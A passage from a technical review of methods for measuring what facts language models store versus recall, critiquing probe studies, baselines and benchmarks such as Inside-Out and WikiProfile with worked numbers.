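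Reporting only the best of many settings can inflate measured recall. Suppose a readout contains no information about the answers and has a 10% chance of getting each of 24 questions right. Any one setting will get 2.4 right on average, but the best of 36 independent settings will get about 6, or 25%. The real inflation would be smaller because neighbouring layers give similar results, but comparing the best setting with a 10% baseline would still be misleading.

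The remedy is to repeat the entire search on the control. If the experimenter tries 36 settings on the true answers, the baseline should be the best result from the same 36 settings on shuffled answers. If a fact counts as recovered when any of 20 prompts succeeds, each false fact should also get 20 chances. In Yin and colleagues' tests, LLaMA2 accepted 13.9% of counterfactual statements when it judged one wording of each, and 36.5% when any wording could count. It accepted 44.2% of true statements when any wording could count, so the difference under the same rule is less than 8 points. Comparing the 44.2% with the 13.9% would give a difference of about 30 points and suggest substantial knowledge.

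Choosing the settings on one set of facts and measuring recall on another removes much of this inflation. But it doesn't help if the search has learned which answers are common, as some optimised prompts for BERT have, so an experimenter still needs the shuffled baseline.

### Consistent answers that are not recall

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRISM, a method for collecting examples in which a model's answer probably comes from a stored fact, a shortcut or a guess, along with ordinary sentences that don't call for a fact. An answer counts as confident if it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of a question, and as a guess if it appears there for only one.

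Consistency excludes many lucky guesses, but a model can also be consistent about something it has never learned. GPT-2 XL repeatedly named Ukraine as the country of Serok Nuvrome, a person Saynova and colleagues had made up. Across seven relations, they collected 8,352 predictions about invented subjects that passed the consistency test and matched one known shortcut. They used three filters to detect shortcuts:

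- the answer overlaps with the subject's name;
- the model gives the same answer when asked where that name is common;
- the model gives the same answer when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the subject.

An answer counted as exact recall only if it was correct, passed the consistency test and triggered none of these filters. The subject's Wikipedia page also needed a popularity score above 1,000, based on page views. For GPT-2 XL, 191 facts met all these conditions.

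The filters missed some shortcuts, as another 1,771 predictions about invented subjects were consistent but triggered no filter. For example, GPT-2 XL connected the fictional Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. PRISM therefore also requires that the subject be well known.

Saynova and colleagues then examined 1,209 facts from CounterFact that GPT-2 XL gets right and that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. They found that 510 might depend on shortcuts and that about 365, including 172 of those 510, were so obscure that the model probably hadn't memorised them. About 478 remained as probable cases of exact recall. Some of those may still be guesses, because CounterFact has only one prompt per fact, so the team couldn't test whether the model's answers were consistent across prompts.

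GPT-2 XL may still store many of the other 731 facts, as with the easy facts in LAMA, because the filters show only that a shortcut was available. Strict filtering gives a more trustworthy lower bound, but it doesn't settle whether the model stores the facts that were removed.

Measurements inside the network suggest that the categories reflect different processes. When Saynova and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to the subject in GPT-2 XL, the probability of the answer dropped by up to 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesses, but hardly at all for shortcuts. A small classifier trained on similar measurements identified the category in 72% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. However, the exact recall examples all involved well-known subjects and the shortcut examples all involved invented ones, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell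 familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

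## Answers a model can rank first but does not generate

A model that fails to produce a correct answer may still respond to it differently from wrong answers when shown both. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave models candidate answers and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, to score them. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. If those rankings draw on facts stored in the model, even that many attempts can miss part of what it knows. But some of the probe's success could come from including the correct answer among the candidates or from training the probe on labelled examples.

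### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by comparing answers in pairs. For a fact such as (France, capital, Paris), they consider all the ways of naming the correct object and all plausible wrong answers of the same type, here other cities. A scoring function S gives every answer to a question q a number. K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher number:

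K = (pairs with S(q, correct) > S(q, wrong)) / (all pairs)

The full definition averages this share over every wording of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the correct answer wins every pair under every wording, and 0 otherwise. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5, and a tie counts as a loss. (K is a number for one fact here, not the set of known facts in the proof of the lower bound.)

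The value of K depends on the scoring function, so the same definition can compare two kinds of score. An external score may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score T does better than every external score by more than a margin Δ:

mean K under T > highest mean K under any external score + Δ

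### The experiment

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) on about 1,700 questions each. The questions covered four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label and a book's author. These answers are hard to guess and rarely ambiguous, whereas a place of birth could be given as a city, a state or a country.

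Each model answered every question once by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, and 1,000 more times by random sampling from its own probabilities. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged which answers were correct. Exact string matching would have found only 19% to 40% of the correct ones, depending on the relation. In 64% of cases the gold answer was not among the model's answers, so the researchers added it to the list. They used only one wording of each question because scoring so many answers already took a lot of computation.

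They compared the probe with three external scores:

- the probability that the model would write the answer;
- the same probability adjusted for length, by taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens;
- P(True), the probability of the letter A when the model must reply A if a proposed answer is correct and B if it is not.

The linear probe multiplies the hidden state for a question and answer by a set of weights, adds an offset, and converts the result into a probability that the answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and used about 200 more to choose which layer's hidden state to use.

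The probe's training data included only questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding. Each question came with a correct answer and an incorrect one, which was sampled at a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more frequent. If the correct answers had come from questions the model knew and the incorrect ones from questions it did not, the probe could have learned to recognise known questions rather than correct answers.

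The probe gave a higher mean K than any external score for all 12 combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. Its advantage over the best external score averaged 40%: 57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama and, by implication, about 49% for Mistral. These percentages are relative increases in the share of pairs ranked correctly, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. They don't mean that the models store 40% more facts than they express.

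### One question under four scores

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 gave these scores to six candidates:

| Candidate | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈0 | .001 | .980 | .465 |
| Volvo (correct) | .012 | .110 | .926 | .080 |
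| BMW | .761 | .873 | .941 | .024 |
| BMW Group | .001 | .114 | .980 | .065 |
| BMW engines | ≈0 | .036 | .245 | .028 |
| Stellantis | ≈0 | .041 | ≈0 | .002 |
| **K** | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so three pairs are in the right order. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which leaves two. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" ranks above two. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

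The probe gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below .5, so a cutoff of .5 would have rejected all six candidates. K, however, depends only on the order in which the probe ranks them.

The example explains the calculation well, but it is weak evidence of stored knowledge. Both correct answers contain "Volvo", which is in the question, and none of the wrong ones do. A rule that preferred answers sharing a word with the question would also have a K of 1. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the whole gold answer, but this one contains only "Volvo", not "Volvo Buses".

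### Answers missing from 1,000 attempts

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. Gekhman and colleagues report in their introduction that for 9% of questions, the probe scored the gold answer above every incorrect candidate although the model had never generated that answer. Later they give a figure of 7.2%, which counts only questions where no correct answer appeared in any form, the gold answer had a probability below 1%, and K* was 1.

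The probability condition can hardly explain the difference, because an answer with a probability of 1% would fail to appear in 1,000 samples only about once in 23,000 cases. More likely, the 9% includes questions that the model answered correctly in another form. On the Volvo question, for example, Gemma sampled "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses".

The smaller figure is about 13% of the questions that had no correct sample. For the spouse questions, a random ranking would put the gold answer first less than 0.5% of the time, because each question had more than 200 different candidates on average.

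A related test shows that a probe can score well on K without ranking a correct answer first. Choosing among the sampled answers, the probe was right on 23.7% of questions, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. Adding the missing gold answers to the lists raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. The gain was 11.9 percentage points for Mistral, 9.1 for Llama and only 3.9 for Gemma, the model with the largest gap in K. For Gemma, most of the probe's advantage therefore came from ordering pairs better without ranking unsampled answers first.

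Sampling also produced correct answers that the models may not have known. At least one correct answer appeared for about 44% of questions, nearly twice as many as the probe got right. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these correct answers were guesses. An answer with a 0.1% probability per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

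P(True), which scores an answer by asking the model to check it, was the best external score for every model and relation. Part of the gap between the answers a model writes and the answers it can rank first can therefore be detected without access to its hidden states.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how this difference between generation and verification arises. They trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements of invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They tested generation by asking for the cure, and verification by asking whether a proposed cure was correct. Doing well on verification required accepting the true answer and rejecting a false one.

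In every model, verification improved before generation, and it could be well above chance while generation was still near zero. After further training on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy. One likely reason is that verifying a fact requires only a choice between two replies, whereas generating it requires producing the right sequence of tokens from the whole vocabulary.

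Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 with stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The models were poor at both verifying and generating the least documented facts. As coverage increased, verification improved first and generation caught up later.

However, accepting a true answer is not enough to show knowledge. After Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new version of an invented fact, the models generated the new answer but still accepted the old one. K deals with this by requiring the correct answer to score higher than the wrong one. *RankAlign* (2025) also uses scores for many candidates instead of single replies, and measures how closely a model's scores when generating answers match its scores when checking them.

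### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe with enough parameters and training examples can learn a task even if the hidden states contain nothing specific to it. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. No rule of language predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

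selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an additional layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes scored almost the same on the real task, but the larger one could have memorised nearly all of it.

Gekhman and colleagues did not train a control probe of this kind, but their design prevents simple memorisation because the probe is linear and the test questions differ from the training questions. The probe could still have learned which answers are often correct, since many performers share a record label. That can't explain its advantage on questions about spouses, where nearly every question has a different answer.

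An experimenter could adapt the control by randomly swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" between the two answers to each training question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar method, shuffling labels only among hidden states from the same position in a chain of reasoning. This keeps any advantage that comes from position alone and removes the rest. However, a good score on random labels does not always mean that the probe itself learned them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, although the paper's other tests suggested that it learned little by itself.

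Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels and she must send them to Bob. She sends the first block without help from a probe, at one bit per label if there are two equally likely labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block more briefly. They retrain the probe after each block. A label to which the current probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is:

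description length = sum of −log₂ p(label | hidden state, earlier labels)

If correctness follows a simple pattern in the hidden states, the probe learns it early and the later labels take very few bits to encode. A probe that has to memorise the labels needs many more bits, even if it ends up just as accurate. Gekhman and colleagues did not compute a description length, but they found that 1,000 training questions worked almost as well as 2,000, which suggests that their probe did not need much data.

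### Usable information

A more basic puzzle is what it means for a hidden state to contain information about correctness. A question and a candidate answer already determine whether the answer is correct, and the model computes the hidden state from them. In Shannon's information theory, no computation on a text can add information about something the text already determines, so the hidden state would contain no information about correctness beyond what is in the text.

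Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, resolve this by measuring only the information that a limited observer can use. An encrypted message contains the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, but it is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. For a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers, the usable information that X provides about Y is:

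I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log p(Y) that any predictor in V can achieve when given X, and H_V(Y) is the same quantity without X. Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase with processing, for example when someone decrypts a message. Similarly, a language model can turn the words "Volvo Buses" into a vector that a linear classifier can use to identify the answer as correct.

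A probe can fail to extract information that a representation contains. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation that encodes something in a highly nonlinear form can have a lot of total information but very little usable information. This may be why LREs missed most of the company CEOs that GPT-J could name.

### Uncertainty about the question

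Many probes predict whether a model's single answer to a question will be correct. They can do this by detecting how difficult the question is, without detecting any particular fact. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states from the question alone to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Another model's hidden states often worked nearly as well as the model's own, since any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. A model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where the two models differed, but none in mathematics.

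*Inside-Out* largely avoids this problem because it compares answers to the same question. For a linear probe with weights w, the order of two answers depends only on:

w · h(q, correct) − w · h(q, wrong)

Anything the two hidden states share, including a general sign that the question is difficult, cancels out. A probe that detected only difficulty would give every candidate the same score, so all the pairs would be ties and K would be 0. *LUMOS* (2026) also trains a probe on one correct and one incorrect answer per question, but reports the probe's average score on correct answers. That average does not cancel out what the answers share, so a familiar question can raise it by raising the score of every answer.

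Detecting a model's uncertainty about a fact is equally weak evidence that the model lacks it. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) argues that facts a model fails to give are "missing knowledge, not failed extraction", partly because a probe can identify them from hidden states. But the probe could detect the same signal when the model has stored a fact and cannot recall it. The paper accepts this possibility and argues that the difference doesn't matter in practice.

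### Elimination and plausibility

A model can sometimes rank the right answer first without having stored the fact. It might link all the sampled names to other people's marriages and have no information about the true spouse, whose name could then come first by elimination. Gekhman and colleagues reply that ranking every candidate correctly is much more likely to reflect knowledge of the fact than judging single statements correctly. This is reasonable, but K* covers only the listed candidates, and the model may never have sampled the wrong answers that would have been hardest to reject.

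The probe could also favour answers that look right. Sampling the wrong answers from the model reduces this risk, because it produces plausible ones such as "BMW". The probe also ranked some answers first that the model gave a probability below 1%, so it was not just copying the model's output probabilities. But it could have learned to prefer standard names, because every correct training answer exactly matched the dataset's name for the object, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce odd text. In the test, the researchers added the missing gold answers in that same standard form.

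Removing the question tests whether a probe needs it to pick out the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports this test on logic problems, in which a small model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The probe's AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. It was 0.96 with the premises and 0.82 without them, so much of the probe's success came from the conclusion alone. When the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones but with the roles swapped, the AUC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

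When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the hidden states of a 4-billion-parameter model. Incorrect conclusions were often fragments, which are easy to spot. Names of spouses and manufacturers offer fewer such clues, but Gekhman and colleagues report no test with the question removed.

Such a test would matter most for the answers that never appeared in 1,000 attempts. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that signals of truth in hidden states tend to depend on the link between question and answer when the model knows the fact, and on patterns within the answer when it doesn't. An experimenter could take the gold answers from other questions about the same relation, add them as candidates, and count how often the probe ranks one of them first. If this happened 5% of the time,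 correcting for guesses would reduce the 13% figure for unsampled answers to about 8%.

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) addresses the problem in training by adding "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to tell whether that word fits. Half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones get "True", and the rest get "False", so an answer's length or style alone predicts the label no better than chance. The design does not entirely separate plausibility from truth, because a probe could still succeed if the model computes whether "True" fits a plausible-looking answer.

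### Truth and the model's own judgement

A probe may also track whether the model would accept an answer, which usually matches whether the answer is correct. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) sampled correct and incorrect answers from four models and asked each model whether its own answers were right. Lu focused on correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed.

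Lu found a direction in the hidden states that separated correct from incorrect answers in mathematics and applied it to questions about film actors, then found one from the film questions and applied it to mathematics. In all eight tests, the direction favoured the endorsed wrong answers over the rejected correct ones in 57% to 87% of pairs, even though Lu had used only correctness labels to find it.

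Gekhman and colleagues' training data would not have separated the two signals either, because a model probably judges its own greedy answers correct and most high-temperature ones wrong. However, their probe ranked answers better than P(True), which directly measures the model's judgement, so the probe was not simply reproducing the model's reply to that prompt. Lu's result also concerns cases selected because the model's judgement was wrong. It shows that a probe's score can't be taken as a general measure of truth, but a model that internally ranks the true spouse above hundreds of others may well have stored the fact.

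Wrong answers that the model strongly associates with the subject are especially likely to mislead a probe. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states for these errors largely overlap with those for correct answers. "BMW" is probably such an error, because BMW makes an engine called the B58, but the probe still ranked it below both correct answers.

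### External scores that might do better

The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every external score, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. Each score used one prompt per model, which they had not tried to optimise. The probe was also trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores had no training. The claim that a fact is hidden from the output therefore rests partly on a failure to extract it from the output. A better prompt or a trained combination of output scores might extract it.

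Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logic questions, and it answered YES to all of them, although half the conclusions were invalid. The model always scored YES above NO, but usually by a smaller margin when the conclusion was invalid. This margin, which requires no training to compute, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. A trained probe reached 0.96, which on its own would have looked like strong evidence of hidden knowledge. Moving the cutoff for answering YES raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the AUC was 0.980 for the margin and 0.989 for the probe.

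They conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. This goes too far for *Inside-Out*. P(True) there compares only the letters A and B, so it rises whenever A's score rises relative to B's:

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

It therefore ranks answers in the same order as the difference between the scores. A badly placed cutoff cannot lower K, and the probe still did better. Villuri and colleagues' tasks also supply all the premises, so they test reasoning more than recall of stored facts.

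Taken literally, the definition's "every external score" includes scores trained on the model's exact token probabilities. A model computes its token scores from the last hidden state h as W h + b. Because the vocabulary usually has many more tokens than h has numbers, someone with all the exact token probabilities could normally recover h. A trained external score could then do anything that a linear probe on the last layer can do. Hidden knowledge in the strictest sense would therefore have to come from earlier layers, in a form that the last layer has lost or made harder to read.

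*Conditional probing* (2021) offers a more practical comparison. An experimenter trains one probe on a set of output scores B, and another on B together with the hidden state h. The information that the hidden state adds about correctness Y is:

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

Both probes get the same training, and the comparison doesn't count information in the hidden state that the output scores already contain. If B included P(True) under several wordings, as well as each answer's probability with and without the question, a positive result would be much stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than outperforming three separate scores.

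Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, provide some support from another kind of test. They trained one probe to identify the correct option and another to identify the option the model would choose. Across two model families, the first probe was more accurate than the models' own answers. But those answers were the options the models generated, so making better use of the models' output scores might also close some of the gap.

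### First tokens inside the network

In *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) report a partial replication on factual recall that includes the control *Inside-Out* lacks. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions each from PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. For cases where the first token of the gold answer did not rank first in the output, they tested whether a trained probe could use the middle layers to distinguish that token from up to eight first tokens of other answers to the same relation.

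The probe succeeded in 27% to 31% of these failures, depending on the model. A control probe, trained with a random candidate marked as correct, succeeded in 10% to 15%, close to the 11% expected from a random choice among nine. The difference was at least 13.8 percentage points in every model, so the candidate list and training procedure do not fully explain the result.

Two other readouts, one of them the logit lens, found the right token in 23% to 43% of failures, but often in different ones. The right token was found by all three readouts in only 10% to 16% of failures.

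A model may also be unable to complete an answer whose first token can be read from its hidden states. When Ruscio and Thompson altered the final hidden state to favour the gold token, the models began with it in 83% to 93% of failures but completed a correct answer in only 31% to 38%. Among gold tokens that had trailed the winning token by similar margins, the edit raised the token to first place less often when the logit lens could read it in the middle layers than when it could not.

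## Tests that separate storage from recall

Outsiders cannot train probes on models such as GPT-5, because OpenAI does not release their hidden states. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), tries to separate missing facts from unreachable ones using only a model's answers. For each fact, one set of tasks gives the model the text in which it probably learned the fact, and another asks plain questions without that text. If the model succeeds with the text and fails without it, Calderon and colleagues conclude that the model stores the fact but cannot recall it.

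### Ten tasks for each fact

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One of them is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Each fact comes with ten tasks:

- **Completion.** The model reads the article up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue.
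- **Contextual question.** The model reads the same passage and then a question asking for the bassist's name.
- **Direct questions.** Two wordings of the question ask for the bassist, without the passage.
- **Reverse questions.** Two wordings ask which band Paterson formed with the three others.
- **Multiple choice.** The four direct and reverse questions appear again, each with four options.

Each model answers every task eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the answers. The grade for a task q leaves out answers that are only partly correct or that don't address the question:

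g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model passes a task if its grade is above 0.5, which means at least five correct answers when all eight count. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of the two tasks that include the passage, and as knowing the fact only if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. Neither definition uses the multiple-choice tasks.

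Calderon and colleagues ran 13 models with and without thinking, which is text that a model writes for itself before it answers. They always measured encoding without thinking, since a model that can reason might work out an answer it had not stored. The combinations give five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% |
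| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% |

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98%. Yet 34% of all the facts were ones that GPT-5 had encoded but failed to recall directly. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was 26%. With thinking, these shares fell to 12% and 11%.

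In the Gemma 3 models, encoding failures dropped from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Some of that rise was inevitable, because the larger model stored more facts and a recall failure can only occur with a stored fact.

OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, but Google Research's August 2026 summary of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* still covers the same 13 models, so the profiles of the newer ones are unknown. A newer model does not necessarily score higher. GPT-5.2 encoded 92% of the facts, three percentage points less than GPT-5. *Blind Men and the Elephant* tested 32 models on obscure matters on which documents disagree. The best model gave both accounts for only 52.4% of the questions, and for nearly all the others it gave only one.

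### Either of two against all of four

The two definitions would produce a gap even if the passage made no difference. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each task, with or without the passage. It would succeed in at least one of two tasks for 99% of facts, but in all of four tasks for only 66%. That 33-point gap is about as large as GPT-5's.

Real tasks are not independent, because a model that gets one wording of a question right will usually get the other right too. This makes the effect smaller than in the example, but published figures for GPT-5 suggest it is still large. Without thinking, the model succeeded at both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, at both reverse questions for 74%, and at all four for about 65%.

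These three figures determine how the failures overlap. GPT-5 failed in both directions for only about 8% of encoded facts. In nearly four-fifths of the cases where it encoded a fact but did not "know" it, it could still answer in one direction. The gap between storage and recall therefore depends heavily on which questions count:

| Facts that count as recalled by GPT-5 without thinking | Share of all facts | Gap to the 95% encoded |
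|---|---|---|
| Direct and reverse questions both succeed | 62% | 34 points |
| Direct questions succeed | 79% | 16 points |
| Either direction succeeds | 88% | 7 points |

Under a lenient definition, where a model knows a fact if it can answer correctly under some wording, GPT-5 knew at least 88% of these facts, leaving guesses aside. Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose a strict definition because one correct answer is enough to show storage, while robust knowledge should survive a change in the question's wording or direction. Their definition is reasonable, but "cannot recall 34% of the facts" means that the model fails at least one of four questions about each of those facts, and most readers would take it to mean something worse.

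An appendix repeats the analysis with five other thresholds instead of 0.5. Even at 0.99, where nearly every counted answer has to be correct, the strongest models encoded almost all of the facts, and more than 10% of facts were still known only with thinking. Recall failures made up a larger share of the errors as the threshold rose. The results therefore don't depend on the choice of 0.5. The check doesn't test the effect of "either" and "all", because both definitions use the same threshold, and a stricter threshold naturally excludes more facts under a rule that requires four successes than under one that requires a single success. Comparing the contextual question with the direct question alone would be fairer, since the two differ mainly in the passage.

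The two wordings of each question contributed little to the average gap. One wording stays close to the article, and the other sounds more like a question a person would ask ("the three guys from Friends Again"). Calderon and colleagues compared success rates in 104 tests, covering four pairs of questions for each of the 13 models with and without thinking, and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. The correction is strict, so if the tests treated the two sets of results as independent, they could have missed a difference of four or five points. More importantly, equal success rates do not mean that a model recalls the same facts under both wordings, as Faghih and colleagues' paraphrased questions showed.

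### Whether the passage gives the answer away

Every passage stops before the answer, but it may still make the answer easy to guess. The rules for selecting facts require the passage to allow only one correct answer without making that answer obvious. Gemini 2.5 Pro applied these rules and kept about 12,000 of some 34,000 candidates, and later steps reduced them further.

Its instructions included worked examples. One unacceptable passage was "Airlink is based in Johannesburg" followed by a blank, because anybody can fill in South Africa without knowing the airline. An acceptable passage described Michael Jackson's "Thriller" and ended with a spoken part "performed by the horror actor", where the answer is Vincent Price. However, a model that had never stored who speaks on the record might well guess a famous horror actor. The answer to the passage about Love and Money seems much harder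 to guess, since the passage names the other three founders but gives no hint of Paterson's name.

Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, succeeded at a passage task for only 14% of the facts, so most of the passages don't give away the answer to a model with little knowledge. This is a rough check, because a larger model knows more about horror actors and literary prizes and can guess better.

For the strongest models, though, guessing would have to be extremely common to change the conclusion. GPT-5 would still have stored about 91% of the facts even if it could guess half of the answers it had not stored, using the same correction for guessing as for other scoring rules. The same rate of guessing would lower the bound for Gemma 3 27B from 76% to 53%. Testing a model on passages about events after its training data ends would directly estimate the guessing rate, because the model cannot have stored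 those facts.

The 95–98% figures also describe a favourable set of facts. Calderon and colleagues wanted facts that even small models were likely to have encountered, and dropped any for which a search-assisted model could not find a single clear answer. A model may still store a fact when it fails both passage tasks. For 0.8% of the facts, GPT-5 failed both tasks but answered all four questions correctly with thinking. It may have inferred those answers, but Calderon and colleagues accept that the passage tasks may have missed some stored facts.

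### Rare facts

Models do worse on obscure facts than on popular ones. Calderon and colleagues found that this gap was larger for recall than for encoding in 10 of 13 models, although researchers have usually explained it as a limit on what models can store. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had not stored many of the obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points.

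In relative terms, however, Gemini 3 Pro's encoding failures rose elevenfold between popular and rare facts, from 0.5% to 5.5%, while its recall failures rose less than two and a half times, from 15.4% to 36.7%. Encoding scores near 100% leave little room for a gap in percentage points, so the figures don't establish that rarity affects storage less than recall. Among the rare facts, about 35% were encoded but not directly recalled, more than six times the share that were not encoded. If the passage tasks measure storage, it would therefore be wrong to treat most failures on rare facts as missing facts.

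### Recognising reverse facts

Models that learn "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B, a weakness called the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to write the answer. When they chose from four options, 9 models did better on the reverse questions and the other 4 did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions and fail only to recall it.

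The reverse deficit looks solid. It remained when Calderon and colleagues included every fact, which they checked because counting only encoded facts could have created the deficit, since the passage tasks ask for the same answer as the direct questions. It also remained when they compared answers of the same type, such as people with people.

The claim about recognition is weaker, because a model can pass a multiple-choice question by elimination. The options for Paterson's band are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Friends Again appears in the question as the founders' former band, which leaves three options. A model that links James Grant or Glasgow funk with Love and Money could choose correctly without any information about Paterson.

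Reverse questions also tend to contain extra clues. Many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the reverse question about one of them, *There's Still Tomorrow*, also has to name its director, Paola Cortellesi. A model can then answer from its knowledge of Cortellesi's films without using the fact about the premiere. The open questions contain such clues too, so the reverse deficit might have been larger without them.

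In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models choose a plausible but wrong option. They gave six open models definitions of words and looked at the words that each model failed to produce in 21 attempts. The models usually recognised the right word among four options. When the researchers replaced the right word with the wrong answer that best fitted the definition, the models chose this decoy 28–41% of the time. They chose the right word 48 to 61 percentage points more often when it was an option. Recognition therefore reflected more than a loose fit to the definition, but a loose fit alone could explain a good part of it.

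In their main test, they told the model the first letter of the English word, without offering options, and asked again. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, had answered "isolationism" 21 times when the word was "unilateralism". It answered correctly in all 20 attempts when told that the word began with "u", and in none when given no letter or a wrong one. Across all the English failures, the correct letter raised success by 50 points over a second round of attempts without it. Xia and colleagues caution that the model could be searching for a word that fits both the letter and the definition instead of retrieving one it had linked to that definition. The same doubt applies to the first-token cues that Sok and colleagues gave for facts.

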